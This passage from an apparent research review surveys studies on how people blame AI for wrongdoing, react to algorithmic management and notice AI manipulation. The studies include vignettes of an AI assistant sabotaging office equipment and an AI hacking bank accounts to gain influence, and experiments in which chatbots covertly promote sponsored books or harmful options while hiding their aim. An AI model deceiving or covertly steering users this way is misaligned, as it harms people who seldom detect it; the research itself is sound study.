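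The result for praise is more surprising. People who had just read that AI is fair were much less forgiving of it, though one might expect them to give it the benefit of the doubt. Hu and colleagues argue that disappointment partly makes up for the reaction that is missing when people see little mind in a machine. However, the praise also raised participants' ratings of the AI's agency (from 2.49 to 4.77) and experience (from 2.22 to 3.80), so the experiment cannot separate disappointment from mind perception.

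Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found a similar effect when an AI was described with human traits. Joo drew on real incidents, including one at Stanford's medical centre in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians got a place in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm. In one of Joo's experiments, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status people first in line for vaccines or had censored important news. Some were told that the vaccine program was "Tay", a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys hiking, owns a dog and loves *Star Wars*. Participants found the humanised AI more at fault than the plain program, by about two thirds of a point on a seven-point scale.

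Few participants can have believed the biography, since their average rating of the AI's capacity for feeling and personality rose only from 1.48 to 2.06 out of 7. A name and a pronoun may make it easier to picture a culprit, even for people who do not think the machine feels anything.

In Joo's last experiment, a guitar-playing AI called Tony showed violent cartoons to a three-year-old. Participants assigned Tony a larger share of the responsibility than they assigned a nameless algorithm, and they assigned the company a smaller share when the AI was Tony. Both results only just reached significance on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction, and neither would have passed the more usual two-tailed test.

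The company's smaller share suggests that human likeness could turn an AI into a scapegoat, but the company benefited only when participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties. When participants rated each party separately, blaming the AI more did not lead them to blame anyone else less. The AI also received less blame than the human parties throughout.

### Machines without motives

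A person who insults a stranger or gives women lower marks usually has a bad motive, such as spite or prejudice. The second explanation is that observers judge machines less harshly because they cannot imagine a machine having such motives. If so, observers should be most lenient about acts that seem to require a bad motive, and less lenient when the machine clearly has one.

Some evidence suggests that people judge a machine's act less harshly because they see less intention or prejudice behind it. Maninger and Shank's participants saw the machines' acts as less intentional than the people's. Hu and colleagues cite experiments by Bigman and colleagues (2023) in which participants saw less prejudice behind an algorithm's sex discrimination than behind a person's, which partly explained why they were less outraged by it.

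Researchers can test this more directly by writing the motive into the story. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had participants read about an office assistant that deliberately installed malicious software on company equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. Colleagues then got into trouble for poor work. A comparison group read about an assistant that installed ordinary software and harmed nobody. In each group, the assistant was an AI for some participants and a human for others. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do various immoral things.

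In the second of two experiments, with 684 people, the sabotage raised this rating from 2.38 to 5.17 for the AI and from 2.70 to 5.58 for the human. The increases are nearly identical, as expected if the leniency usually comes from a missing motive. But in the first experiment, the chatbot's rating rose from 2.63 to 4.53 and the human's from 2.67 to 5.30. Manoli and colleagues write that the chatbot's rose more, but their own averages show the opposite. So an explicit motive removed the difference in the second experiment but left a fairly large one in the first. The ratings are also about the assistant's character, which is not quite the same as how wrong the sabotage was.

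Motives are hard to separate from agency, since only something that can plan can plan to hurt someone. The second explanation is probably a more specific version of the first.

### Tools that go wrong

People do not usually think a hammer has done wrong when it hits a thumb. If observers see an AI as a tool, they would probably blame the person who used it, describe the AI's misconduct as a malfunction, and judge the AI less leniently when it acts more independently.

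Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied independence with stories about a bank hack. In one story, a user orders an AI to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does. In another, the user asks it only to make money, and the AI decides to hack the accounts. In a later study, they swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. Participants in the UK and the US rated each party's blame from 0 to 100.

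| Part played in the hack | Blame when an AI played it | Blame when a human played it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked the accounts on orders | 47 | 87 |
| Was asked for money and chose to hack | 74 | 94 |
| Ordered the hack | 57 | 87 |
| Asked only for money | 26 | 50 |

The AI received less blame than the human in every role. In the hacker role, the gap was 40 points when the AI followed orders and 20 points when it chose the method itself. The AI and human figures come from separately recruited groups, so the comparison is weaker than one with random assignment, but differences between the groups are unlikely to account for a 40-point gap.

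So autonomy matters in the way that the tool explanation suggests. But participants still gave 47 out of 100 for blame to an AI that did what its user told it to do, which is more than anyone would give a crowbar used in a burglary. They seem to have thought of the obedient AI as something between a tool and an accomplice.

Additional autonomy had no further effect on blame. In a third version of the story, the AI came up with both the goal and the method, reasoning that money would increase its influence over society. Participants rated its blame at 73, practically the same as when the user had asked for money. This is a problem for the motive explanation, since a wish for power is surely a worse motive than a wish to please the user. Blame apparently depended on whether the AI chose the harmful act.

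Carro and Lagnado interpret these results using the psychologist Mark Alicke's culpable control model, in which observers assess an actor's control by asking whether the actor chose the behaviour freely, how directly it caused the outcome, and whether the actor wanted or foresaw that outcome. An AI that hacks on command causes the loss as directly as a human would. But a human could have refused, so observers infer that a human who went ahead wanted the result. They don't infer this about a machine they think has to obey.

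The tool explanation also fits fairly well with who else gets the blame. The user who ordered the hack received 87, far more than the AI that carried it out. Carro and Lagnado contrast this with earlier research on chains of two humans, in which people usually saw the one who carried out the act as the main cause. In another of their studies, they added a developer who had ignored or skipped security tests. Participants then judged the user less harshly but judged the AI almost the same. They could evidently hold a company and its machine responsible at the same time, at least when the story mentioned the company's mistake.

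In a related experiment, *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), Leib, Köbis and Soraperra let participants punish people who had behaved selfishly after receiving advice from an AI or a human. Participants held people more responsible if they had followed an AI than if they had followed a human, but did not punish them differently. The difference in responsibility is what one would expect if a human adviser, unlike a tool, can share the responsibility.

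There is less evidence that observers see the act as a malfunction. Banks's participants complained of poor performance, but the study had no human comparison, and Maninger and Shank's answer options did not separate a malfunction from an act that was not wrong. The comments about the AI's programming in Wilson's studies almost suggest the opposite, since a program that does what its makers built it to do has not malfunctioned.

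### Clever, so presumably good

The fourth explanation concerns what people expect of an AI before it has done anything wrong. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people who hear that an AI is more intelligent also expect it to be more moral, using nine studies with about 3,900 people.

Many AI safety researchers would consider it a mistake to assume that intelligence alone makes a system behave well. They often cite the orthogonality thesis, which is that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. Stuart Armstrong, who has defended the thesis, asks how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry. Even if the thesis is true, the cleverest current systems may also be the best behaved, because their developers trained them to be.

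In one study, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom, who was not very intelligent. A technical breakthrough then made OmegaAI superhumanly intelligent, or a pill did the same for Tom. Participants expected both to become more moral, Tom by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale and OmegaAI by 1.1. Myers and Everett then defined intelligence more narrowly, as skill at achieving whatever goals one has, and distinguished understanding moral norms from wanting to act on them. Participants still expected moral understanding and motivation to increase with intelligence. They expected understanding to increase equally for the man and the machine, but motivation to increase more for the machine.

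Machines do not always get special treatment. When Myers and Everett asked people directly how much a boost in intelligence would change the agent's morality, the answers were the same for Tom and OmegaAI. People seem to link intelligence with goodness in general, and perhaps more strongly for AI.

The assumption that clever machines are good probably doesn't explain why people excuse an AI. Nobody in these studies judged a wrongful act. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, participants responded more strongly to misconduct by an AI that had impressive powers of thought, and by one that they had just read was fair. If people excused clever machines because they assumed them to be good, making an AI seem cleverer should have weakened the response.

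The assumption could have an effect earlier, at the first question on Malle's path. Someone who trusts a capable system has less reason to check on it and so may not notice its misconduct. This is a guess, and one finding counts against it. In the last study, participants expected the more intelligent AI to be more trustworthy but also more dangerous, so they seem unlikely to stop checking on it.

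### When the machine looks worse

The four explanations so far account for leniency, but they don't easily explain why people sometimes judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same act. If machines get less blame because they seem to have less of a mind, for example, they should always get less.

Hidalgo and colleagues conclude from their experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If a driver hits a pedestrian by accident, most observers will take into account that the driver meant no harm. A machine gets no credit for meaning well, so observers judge it only by the pedestrian's injury. People are harsher on humans when the act looks deliberate, because the human's bad intention counts against them.

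A traffic accident can look worse when a machine causes it. Manoli and colleagues describe a study by Hong in which 248 people read about crashes that the victim either survived or did not. They blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and a more serious accident led to more blame. One possible reason, cited by Hu and colleagues, is that the public expects automated cars to be much safer than human drivers. Carro and Lagnado also report a 2015 finding by Malle and others that people blamed a robot more than a human for not choosing the option that would do the most good overall in a moral dilemma.

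Awad and colleagues (2020) found that when a driver and an automated car share control and both make mistakes, people blame the driver more than the car.

People can judge a machine more leniently than a human even when the injury is visible. In a study by Guidi and colleagues, cited by Hu and colleagues, participants gave an AI that had set off a deadly bomb a shorter prison sentence than they gave a human for the same crime. Hidalgo's rule would predict this because bombings are deliberate, although it is hard to know what participants meant by sending an AI to prison. The rule has more trouble explaining a 2020 finding by Leo and Huh that people were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist than with a human one after a prescription error, even though the error was accidental.

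In some settings the actor may make no difference. Meier, Wylie and Laham reported in 2025 that blame depended on which norm was broken, not on whether a person or a machine broke it. Their result is a reason not to treat every difference found in other studies as a general law.

### One machine's misconduct counts against the others

People can also be harsh on machines as a group while being lenient towards the one that did wrong. Manoli and colleagues asked participants about the assistant that had sabotaged the office and about AIs or humans in general. Participants who had read about the AI saboteur rated AIs in general as more likely to act immorally than those who had read about a harmless AI (3.61 against 2.51). Reading about the human saboteur had almost no effect on ratings of humans in general (4.15 against 4.05).

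Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. They suggest that people see AIs as much alike but know from experience how varied humans are. This would also explain why the double standard did not appear in their first experiment, which asked about narrower groups. In that experiment, a bad human personal assistant damaged the reputation of personal assistants about as much as a bad chatbot damaged the reputation of chatbots.

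Even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely than humans in general to behave immorally. Their opinion of AIs fell further than their opinion of humans, but it had started higher. Longoni and colleagues, whose work Manoli and colleagues build on, found the same larger drop for plain errors. In experiments about government welfare programmes, an algorithm's wrong decision lowered people's confidence in other algorithms more than an official's wrong decision lowered their confidence in other officials.

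Spillover therefore differs from blame because it concerns what people expect next. Someone can decide that AIs are unreliable without holding any of them responsible for a wrong, so people can judge one machine leniently while growing more suspicious of machines in general.

### An explanation for both directions

Malle's path model of blame is the best candidate for explaining both leniency and harshness toward machines, because it has two routes to blame. When an act looks deliberate, blame depends on the actor's reasons. People readily see bad reasons in a human but struggle to see any in a machine, so they blame the human more. When an act looks accidental, blame depends on what the actor should and could have prevented. Observers may then blame a machine more, because it never gets tired or distracted and was built for the job, so it seems to have no excuse.

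The four conditions that researchers have examined most fit into this scheme, though not equally well:

- Apparent intent raises blame for both, and observers are quicker to see it in a person. The widest gaps should therefore occur where a human would obviously have meant it and the machine's intention is unclear.
- Autonomy makes the machine's act look more like a choice. In the hacking stories this halved the gap, and most of the effect came from letting the AI choose the method.
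- Human likeness also makes people less lenient. The evidence comes from several experiments, but most of them did not check whether the humanised AI ended up with as much blame as a person.
- Visible injury leaves no doubt that something bad has happened and sends observers looking for a cause. It seems to make people harsher on machines than on humans mainly when the injury was an accident and they expected the machine to be safe.

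A weakness of the scheme is that it can fit almost any result after the fact. If people forgive the robot pharmacist, one can say they never expected much of it. A fair test would measure, before observers hear about the accident, what they expect a machine to prevent, and then check whether those expectations predict the blame. The experiment by Hu and colleagues, which included praise for AI, comes closest, but the offence was biased hiring rather than an accident, and the praise also changed how people saw the AI's mind.

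Rosa's scheduler has almost none of the features that would lead observers to judge it harshly. It has no name or voice, it caused no injury that a colleague could see, and it doesn't seem to have made a choice. The second route would require observers to believe that a scheduling program should have protected a worker who complained, and few people expect that.

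## Do people notice when an AI takes unfair control of a person?

People usually notice when software controls their work, and many resent it. They seem to object much less to a chatbot whose guidance they asked for, even when they hand it decisions they would normally make themselves. It is less clear whether people mind control more or less *because* a machine exercises it, since two sets of careful experiments found opposite effects.

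Maninger and Shank's participants judged one-line scenes in which a machine oppressed someone else. Most research on control at work instead asks people how they feel, or would feel, about a machine controlling them.

### How software comes to control someone

The most familiar setting for this kind of control is a job. *The algorithmic management paradox* defines algorithmic management as the use of computer systems to allocate tasks, monitor behaviour, evaluate performance, discipline workers and shape their access to future work. Rosa's scheduler allocates shifts and, in effect, disciplines her. Software can also override a choice someone has already made, as when a Wikipedia bot deletes an edit. A chatbot can gain control simply because its user treats it as an authority and follows its recommendations.

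A chatbot user who asks for guidance seems to have agreed to the chatbot's control, unlike staff whose employer imposes a scheduler on them.

An AI can control people fairly, for example by setting the rota that a warehouse needs. Its control becomes subordination when it is unfair, as when the AI penalises a worker for reporting bad brakes. Most experiments measure only whether people dislike being controlled, so they can't show whether people would recognise when control becomes unfair.

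### Watched by a program or by a person

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, ran five experiments with 3,499 people to test whether people accept tracking more readily from an algorithm than from a person. In the first, 117 students chose which version of an app would track them during a test, and 79% chose the algorithm over a human analyst. In the second, 215 business students compared two job offers. Both companies made staff wear a badge that recorded their social interactions, but an algorithm analysed the data at one company and a person analysed it at the other. On a seven-point scale, the students rated their likelihood of accepting at 3.54 for the job with the algorithm and 2.66 for the other. They expected to feel freer under the algorithm and to worry less about what others thought of them.

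Both jobs scored below the midpoint of the scale, though, so the students did not welcome the algorithm. In the fourth experiment, Raveendhran and Fast randomly assigned 1,063 people to imagine working under one of the arrangements, which this time included a company with no monitoring. Of those without monitoring, 82% liked their situation, compared with 47% of those under an algorithm and about 41% of those under a person. Monitoring by a person therefore lowered the share by about 41 points, and replacing the person with an algorithm raised it by only six or seven, a difference that could be due to chance in groups of this size. Most people noticed the control and disliked it, whether a person or an algorithm was monitoring them.

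They may also be wrong to feel relieved that they aren't being judged. In the third experiment, Raveendhran and Fast told half of the participants that the company would use the data for personnel decisions. Those participants still accepted the algorithm more readily than the person. An algorithm that helps decide who gets promoted still evaluates people in a way that affects their pay, even if nobody at the company thinks less of them.

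In one of the four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), people were more likely to criticise monitoring by an AI than by a person. Groups drawn from 157 students met on Zoom to think up themes for an amusement park while either an "AI Technology Feed" or a research assistant monitored them. After three minutes, the monitor told every group that it was not producing enough ideas. When the students later gave feedback on the study, 31% of those monitored by the AI criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those monitored by the assistant. The assistant had entered the room and spoken, whereas the AI had sent a written message, so Schlund and Zitek repeated the experiment with written messages from both. The figures fell to 12% and zero, but the difference remained statistically significant.

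Schlund and Zitek suggest that the purpose of the monitoring explains the conflict. In their last experiment, 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. Those monitored by an algorithm felt less autonomous than those monitored by a person when the company was evaluating them, but not when it only wanted to help them improve. This would fit Raveendhran and Fast's results, since their badges and apps mostly gave people feedback. However, their third experiment also varied the purpose, and people responded better to the algorithm in both cases.

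| Measure (1 to 7) | Purpose | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to accept tracking (Raveendhran and Fast) | Feedback only | 3.28 | 2.81 |
| Willingness to accept tracking (Raveendhran and Fast) | Personnel decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Felt autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | Feedback only | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Felt autonomy (Schlund and Zitek) | Evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |

So purpose is at most part of the explanation. The two teams may also have compared the algorithm with different kinds of human observer. Raveendhran and Fast's analyst read a detailed computer record of someone's behaviour, while Schlund and Zitek's human looked in on a group or reviewed a sample of calls, much as an ordinary supervisor would. People may rank an algorithm below an ordinary supervisor but above an analyst with a complete log of their day.

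Schlund and Zitek quote students who complained that the AI was inaccurate, or that it "went off" while people were just thinking. One student complained that the human monitor "was not nice". These are only a few examples, but they suggest that people sometimes see pressure from a machine as a fault in the product.

Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden surveyed 435 European crowdworkers three times for *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025). They argue that whether workers comply with surveillance, work around it or resist it depends partly on decontextualisation, meaning that a system judges work without its circumstances.

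### Robot bosses

*When your boss is a robot* (Yam, Goh and colleagues, 2022) tested how people react to an abusive robot supervisor. In a laboratory, a robot supervised each of 179 students from an Asian university, alongside a second student who was secretly working for the researchers. For some participants the robot had an animated face, an American accent and the name Paul, while for others it had a blank screen, a mechanical voice and the name Robot 17,541. Whatever the participants did, the robot told them that they had scored far below average and were dragging their team down.

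Participants then rated how abusive the robot had been, giving it an average of 4.84 out of 7. They could also turn a knob to take power away from it, and the researchers said the top setting would put it into something like a coma. In a second study, 164 students watched the robot criticise their partner instead, and the average abuse rating was 5.65. Very few of these observers can have thought the rude robot was merely reporting scores.

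Yam and colleagues conclude that people are more spiteful towards a robot that seems human, but their evidence is indirect. Participants who met Paul thought robots were better able to plan and remember, people who thought this perceived more abuse, and people who perceived more abuse took away more power. But participants who met Paul did not, overall, perceive more abuse or turn the knob further than those who met Robot 17,541. If human likeness increased resentment in this way, another of its effects must have cancelled the increase. The knob is also an odd measure of spite, since the researchers had told participants that the robot used a lot of electricity. The experiment also had no human boss for comparison, so it can't show whether people forgive a robot more than they would a person.

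A Polish experiment compared a robot boss with a human one, although it measured obedience rather than judgement. According to Reporterzy.info, participants at SWPS University renamed computer files while either a humanoid robot called Pepper or a human researcher prompted anyone who paused for more than ten seconds. People renamed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human. According to ScienceBlog's *Robot Bosses Get Less Respect and Lower Results, Study Finds*, they obeyed the robot to a significant degree, but less than they obeyed the human.

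People may have worked more slowly as a form of quiet resistance, or because the robot put less pressure on them. The students in Schlund and Zitek's study also produced fewer ideas under the AI, but how controlled they felt did not predict how many they produced.

Studies of AI managers without a robot body are similarly mixed. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a field experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or future commitment. It also describes five preregistered studies, some with a live manager built on the language model GPT-3, in which people felt lower in status and had more negative emotions under algorithmic management. These results could both be right, because someone can find it demeaning to take orders from a program without thinking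 the orders unfair. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2025) reports that Mingyu Li and T. Bradford Bitterly found that people see AI managers as less benevolent and less trustworthy than human ones because AI managers lack empathy.

### Who made the decision?

Experimenters tell participants whether a person or a program is in charge, but workers often have to guess. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) studied Indian gig workers, who get their jobs through apps, and found that they attributed automated decisions to people such as a team leader, a store manager or a "central team". The workers noticed the control but disagreed with the companies about what was fair, for example when an app recorded a late start after a delay of only five minutes. One worker complained that the company never consulted them.

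These workers did not realise that a program was making the decisions. If they think a team leader made a decision, they have no reason to excuse it because it came from a program. But they may also complain to a team leader who can't change it.

In a warehouse, it may be hard to tell whether an AI or a manager is controlling a worker. According to *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers, managers intervene closely alongside the automated tracking and affect whether a worker can keep up the required pace. If her manager could adjust the program's rota, Rosa might never learn whether the manager or the program had cut her hours.

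People can also feel the effects of control without connecting them to it. A survey of Swedish logistics workers, *Algorithmic management is associated with psychological distress, musculoskeletal pain, and occupational accidents*, found the links in its title. The survey questioned workers only once, so it can't show that the software caused these problems, and other features of heavily automated jobs might explain the links. If the software did contribute, a worker with a sore back might not blame the program that sets the pace.

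Wikipedia's editors could identify what was controlling them much more easily than Rosa can. In 2010, the site was considering ClueBot, a program that deletes vandalism automatically and caught about 70% of it. A study published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026 analysed weeks of public debate over whether to approve the bot. *The rise of the bot boss* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) recounts that contributors objected to a bot that could overrule them, and that their objections led developers to refine its rules, limit its authority and create formal ways to challenge its decisions. Contributors might have objected just as strongly to an overzealous human moderator, but they knew about the bot and had somewhere to discuss it, and Rosa has neither advantage.

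### When users ask for control

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of invited control, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. This definition is broader than subordination, since a chatbot can leave someone with a false belief without controlling them.

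A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower the user. One Claude model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, asking whether to send a message now is mild, and handing over many decisions in several areas of life is severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient test with only four levels, so the rates below are rough.

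Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, which concerned beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. In some conversations, the chatbot wrote romantic messages word for word, told the user how many hours to wait before sending them and supplied the next message when the user came back.

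Sharma and colleagues separately counted users who treated the chatbot as an authority, which they call authority projection. In mild cases, users called the AI the expert on some subject. In severe cases, they called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and deferred to it about money and relationships. Among 539 conversations with moderate or severe authority projection, the most common role for the AI was expert, mentor or adviser. Some of the others were role-play, and in some the classifier had mistaken a user giving orders for one who was submitting. So the count overstates how many people really submit to a chatbot.

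Treating the AI as an authority does not count as disempowerment in this study, since people reasonably treat doctors that way. But among conversations with at least moderate potential to disempower the user, signs of actual disempowerment were more common when the user treated the AI as an authority. This is only a correlation. People who already doubt their own judgement may be more likely both to look for an authority and to act against their values.

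Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Developers can use such ratings to train models. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions all received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Sharma and colleagues grouped the ratings by the kind of distortion, so the ratings don't show how people who called the chatbot "Master" felt about it.

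Nobody asked the same users for a second rating weeks later, so the closest evidence comes from conversations in which users came back and described what had happened. Some regretted sending a message the chatbot had written, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which the chatbot had distorted someone's actions or value judgements got far fewer thumbs up than average. But the classifier checked for regret or resentment before putting a conversation in either group, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the conversations were selected.

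The ratings for distorted beliefs are more informative, because the classifier did not require regret in those cases. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs up than average, and most of them went on believing it. This is good evidence that the harm goes unnoticed, but it doesn't show that people miss it because an AI is involved, since a person whose friend confirms their suspicions about the neighbours is probably grateful too.

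### Is it wrong to guide someone who asked for it?

One could argue that an adult who asks for guidance and follows it has not been wronged. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They do not consider deference a problem in itself, and they note that adults sometimes choose relationships where they give up authority. Someone who dreads writing to a landlord may be better off letting a chatbot do it, and it would be condescending to call that subordination.

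Consent covers only what the person understood and was free to decline. A user who asks for help with one message has not agreed to rely on the chatbot for the next hundred, and a user in a crisis may not be able to consent to much. Patients can defer to doctors fairly safely because doctors have ethical training and a duty to act in the patient's interests. Sharma and colleagues worry most about deference without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

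A practical test for telling help from subordination is whether the person can refuse, appeal or leave. Rosa can't refuse her rota, doesn't know there is anything to appeal against and would lose her wages if she left. Wikipedia's contributors couldn't change ClueBot themselves, but they could appeal to a committee that decided what the bot was allowed to do. The user with the landlord can ignore the draft.

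Heavy chatbot users are a harder case. They can close the window at any time, but some users whom Sharma and colleagues classed as severely dependent kept returning after saying they meant to act on their own, and became distressed about message limits. Arguing with the chatbot is also a poor form of appeal, because a sycophantic chatbot may simply agree. Users need someone else to appeal to, but in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence, the user's other sources of support were missing, estranged or rejected.

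A user who passes all three tests may still be harmed. If a chatbot has convinced someone of a conspiracy theory, that person can still refuse its advice, ask a friend or stop using it, but sees no reason to.

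## Can people tell when an AI is manipulating them?

People usually can't tell when an AI is manipulating them, at least when it hides its aim and nobody warns them. In one large experiment, most shoppers chose a product that a chatbot was secretly promoting, and fewer than a quarter noticed any bias. People notice more when the chatbot is crude or when a warning explains what it is doing. We don't know whether people are better at spotting manipulation by a human, because researchers have hardly tested it.

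Rosa could at least see that her hours had fallen, but someone manipulated by an AI may feel that their choice was their own. Manipulation means covertly steering a person's beliefs or choices towards a hidden aim. A person can notice the attempt and still go along with it, or resist it without recognising it, so the better experiments measure noticing and influence separately.

### Two thousand people choose a book

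Google shows adverts in its AI search summaries, and OpenAI has tested them in ChatGPT. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what could happen if the chatbot itself did the selling. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, and the readers expected to receive the book afterwards. The software made a random fifth of the books on display "sponsored". Each participant used one of five versions of the shop:

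- A search engine put sponsored books at the top of each page without saying so.
- A chatbot listed a sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- A chatbot had instructions to talk people into sponsored books and never admit it.
- A chatbot tried just as hard to persuade, but participants got a warning at the start and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
- A chatbot had instructions to persuade people subtly, without raising suspicion.

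| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Books named that were sponsored | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasive chatbot | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

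People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. People using the search engine did so only slightly more often, and using a chatbot instead made little difference unless it was instructed to persuade. The chatbots ran on five models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b), and results did not differ significantly between them. In the two undisclosed persuasive versions, the instructions also included a statement that participants had consented to deception, so the experiment doesn't show how readily these models would do the same to real customers.

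The chatbots rarely told outright lies. They praised the sponsored book heavily in nearly every conversation and often linked it to the shopper's tastes. But the best predictors of a sponsored choice were tactics used on the other books, such as adding caveats or describing them blandly. These are only correlations, since each chatbot picked its own tactics, but they suggest one reason people miss the steering. A shopper can spot heavy praise, but would need to know the other books to notice the chatbot underselling them.

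### Few people notice, but those who do are mostly right

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations. Those who said yes then picked out the books they thought the system had favoured. A participant's detection score is the percentage of the books they picked out that were sponsored, and anyone who answered no scores zero.

The average score is therefore roughly the noticing rate multiplied by the accuracy of those who noticed. With the persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of people noticed bias and 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives 17.9%. Even if every book they named had been sponsored, the score would have risen only to 22.3%, because nearly all of the failure comes from people who did not notice any bias.

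The others might not have been as accurate if someone had told them to look. The 80.1% comes from 90 people, who may have been unusually alert. It also leaves out any sponsored books they failed to name.

Some reports of bias were probably false alarms. With the search engine, 11.7% of people reported bias, but the books they named were sponsored only slightly more often than guesses would have been. If about that many people would report bias regardless, the persuasive chatbot made only about another 11% suspicious. The rate with the subtle chatbot was statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the search engine. Still, a few of the people who reported bias in the subtle chatbot had clearly detected it, since about two thirds of the books they named were sponsored.

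The subtle chatbot persuaded far fewer people than the blunt one, but its success rate was still 18 percentage points higher than the search engine's.

It is more puzzling that only 39.9% noticed bias after a warning and with labels on the screen. The wording of the question may partly explain this, since someone who sees an openly labelled advert might not call it bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels but did not connect them with how the chatbot was arguing. Because this version discloses its aim, it is also closer to ordinary advertising than to manipulation.

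The labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, which is not statistically significant. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may still help.

### Did the shoppers lose anything?

The steering may not have harmed these shoppers. The software picked the sponsored books at random from those that matched the request, so on average they should have suited the shopper as well as the other matches did. Participants in all five versions were about equally confident that they had chosen a good book.

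Salvi and colleagues also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Among people who had used the persuasive chatbot, 37.6% kept the book, compared with 33.1% of those who had used the search engine, and the difference could be due to chance. They infer that the chatbots had created genuine conviction, which is a strong conclusion to draw from this result. About two thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, so most of them can't have cared much about their choice. People who care so little have little reason to be on guard, and they might watch a chatbot more closely when buying a car.

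Some people did mind once they knew. After revealing which books were sponsored, the researchers repeated the offer. In the persuasive-chatbot group, 26 people who had kept their book now took the dollar, about one in six of those who had kept it. In the search group 10 people did, or about one in thirteen. (Five people in each group switched the other way.)

### Bad advice about money and feelings

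The harm is clearer in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 233 people faced imaginary decisions about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying an excessive product or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI and rated them again. Some talked to a neutral AI, some to one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and some to one with the same hidden aim and a set of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

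| Decision | AI | Shifts to a harmful option | Found the AI helpful | Mentioned suspicion unprompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Financial | Hidden aim | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Financial | Hidden aim and tactics | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Emotional | Hidden aim and tactics | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

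(The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, 35.8% for the neutral AI and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim. The gap is large either way.)

Sabour and colleagues take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that most participants were unaware of the manipulation. That inference is shaky, because someone can find an adviser both useful and a bit pushy. The suspicion figures are better evidence, but they are a minimum. Nobody asked participants about ulterior motives, so the figures count only people who brought them up.

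The tactics did not make the AI more effective, but in the financial decisions they seem to have made participants more suspicious of it. Judging from the percentages, each group had about 38 people, so 11 were suspicious of the AI that used the tactics and 5 of the AI that did not. This hints that an AI with a hidden aim and no special technique can do as much damage while attracting less attention.

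### Counting tactics in the transcript

Two large studies suggest that spotting manipulative language in a transcript is a poor guide to whether it worked, even though a reader may notice manipulation that the person in the conversation missed.

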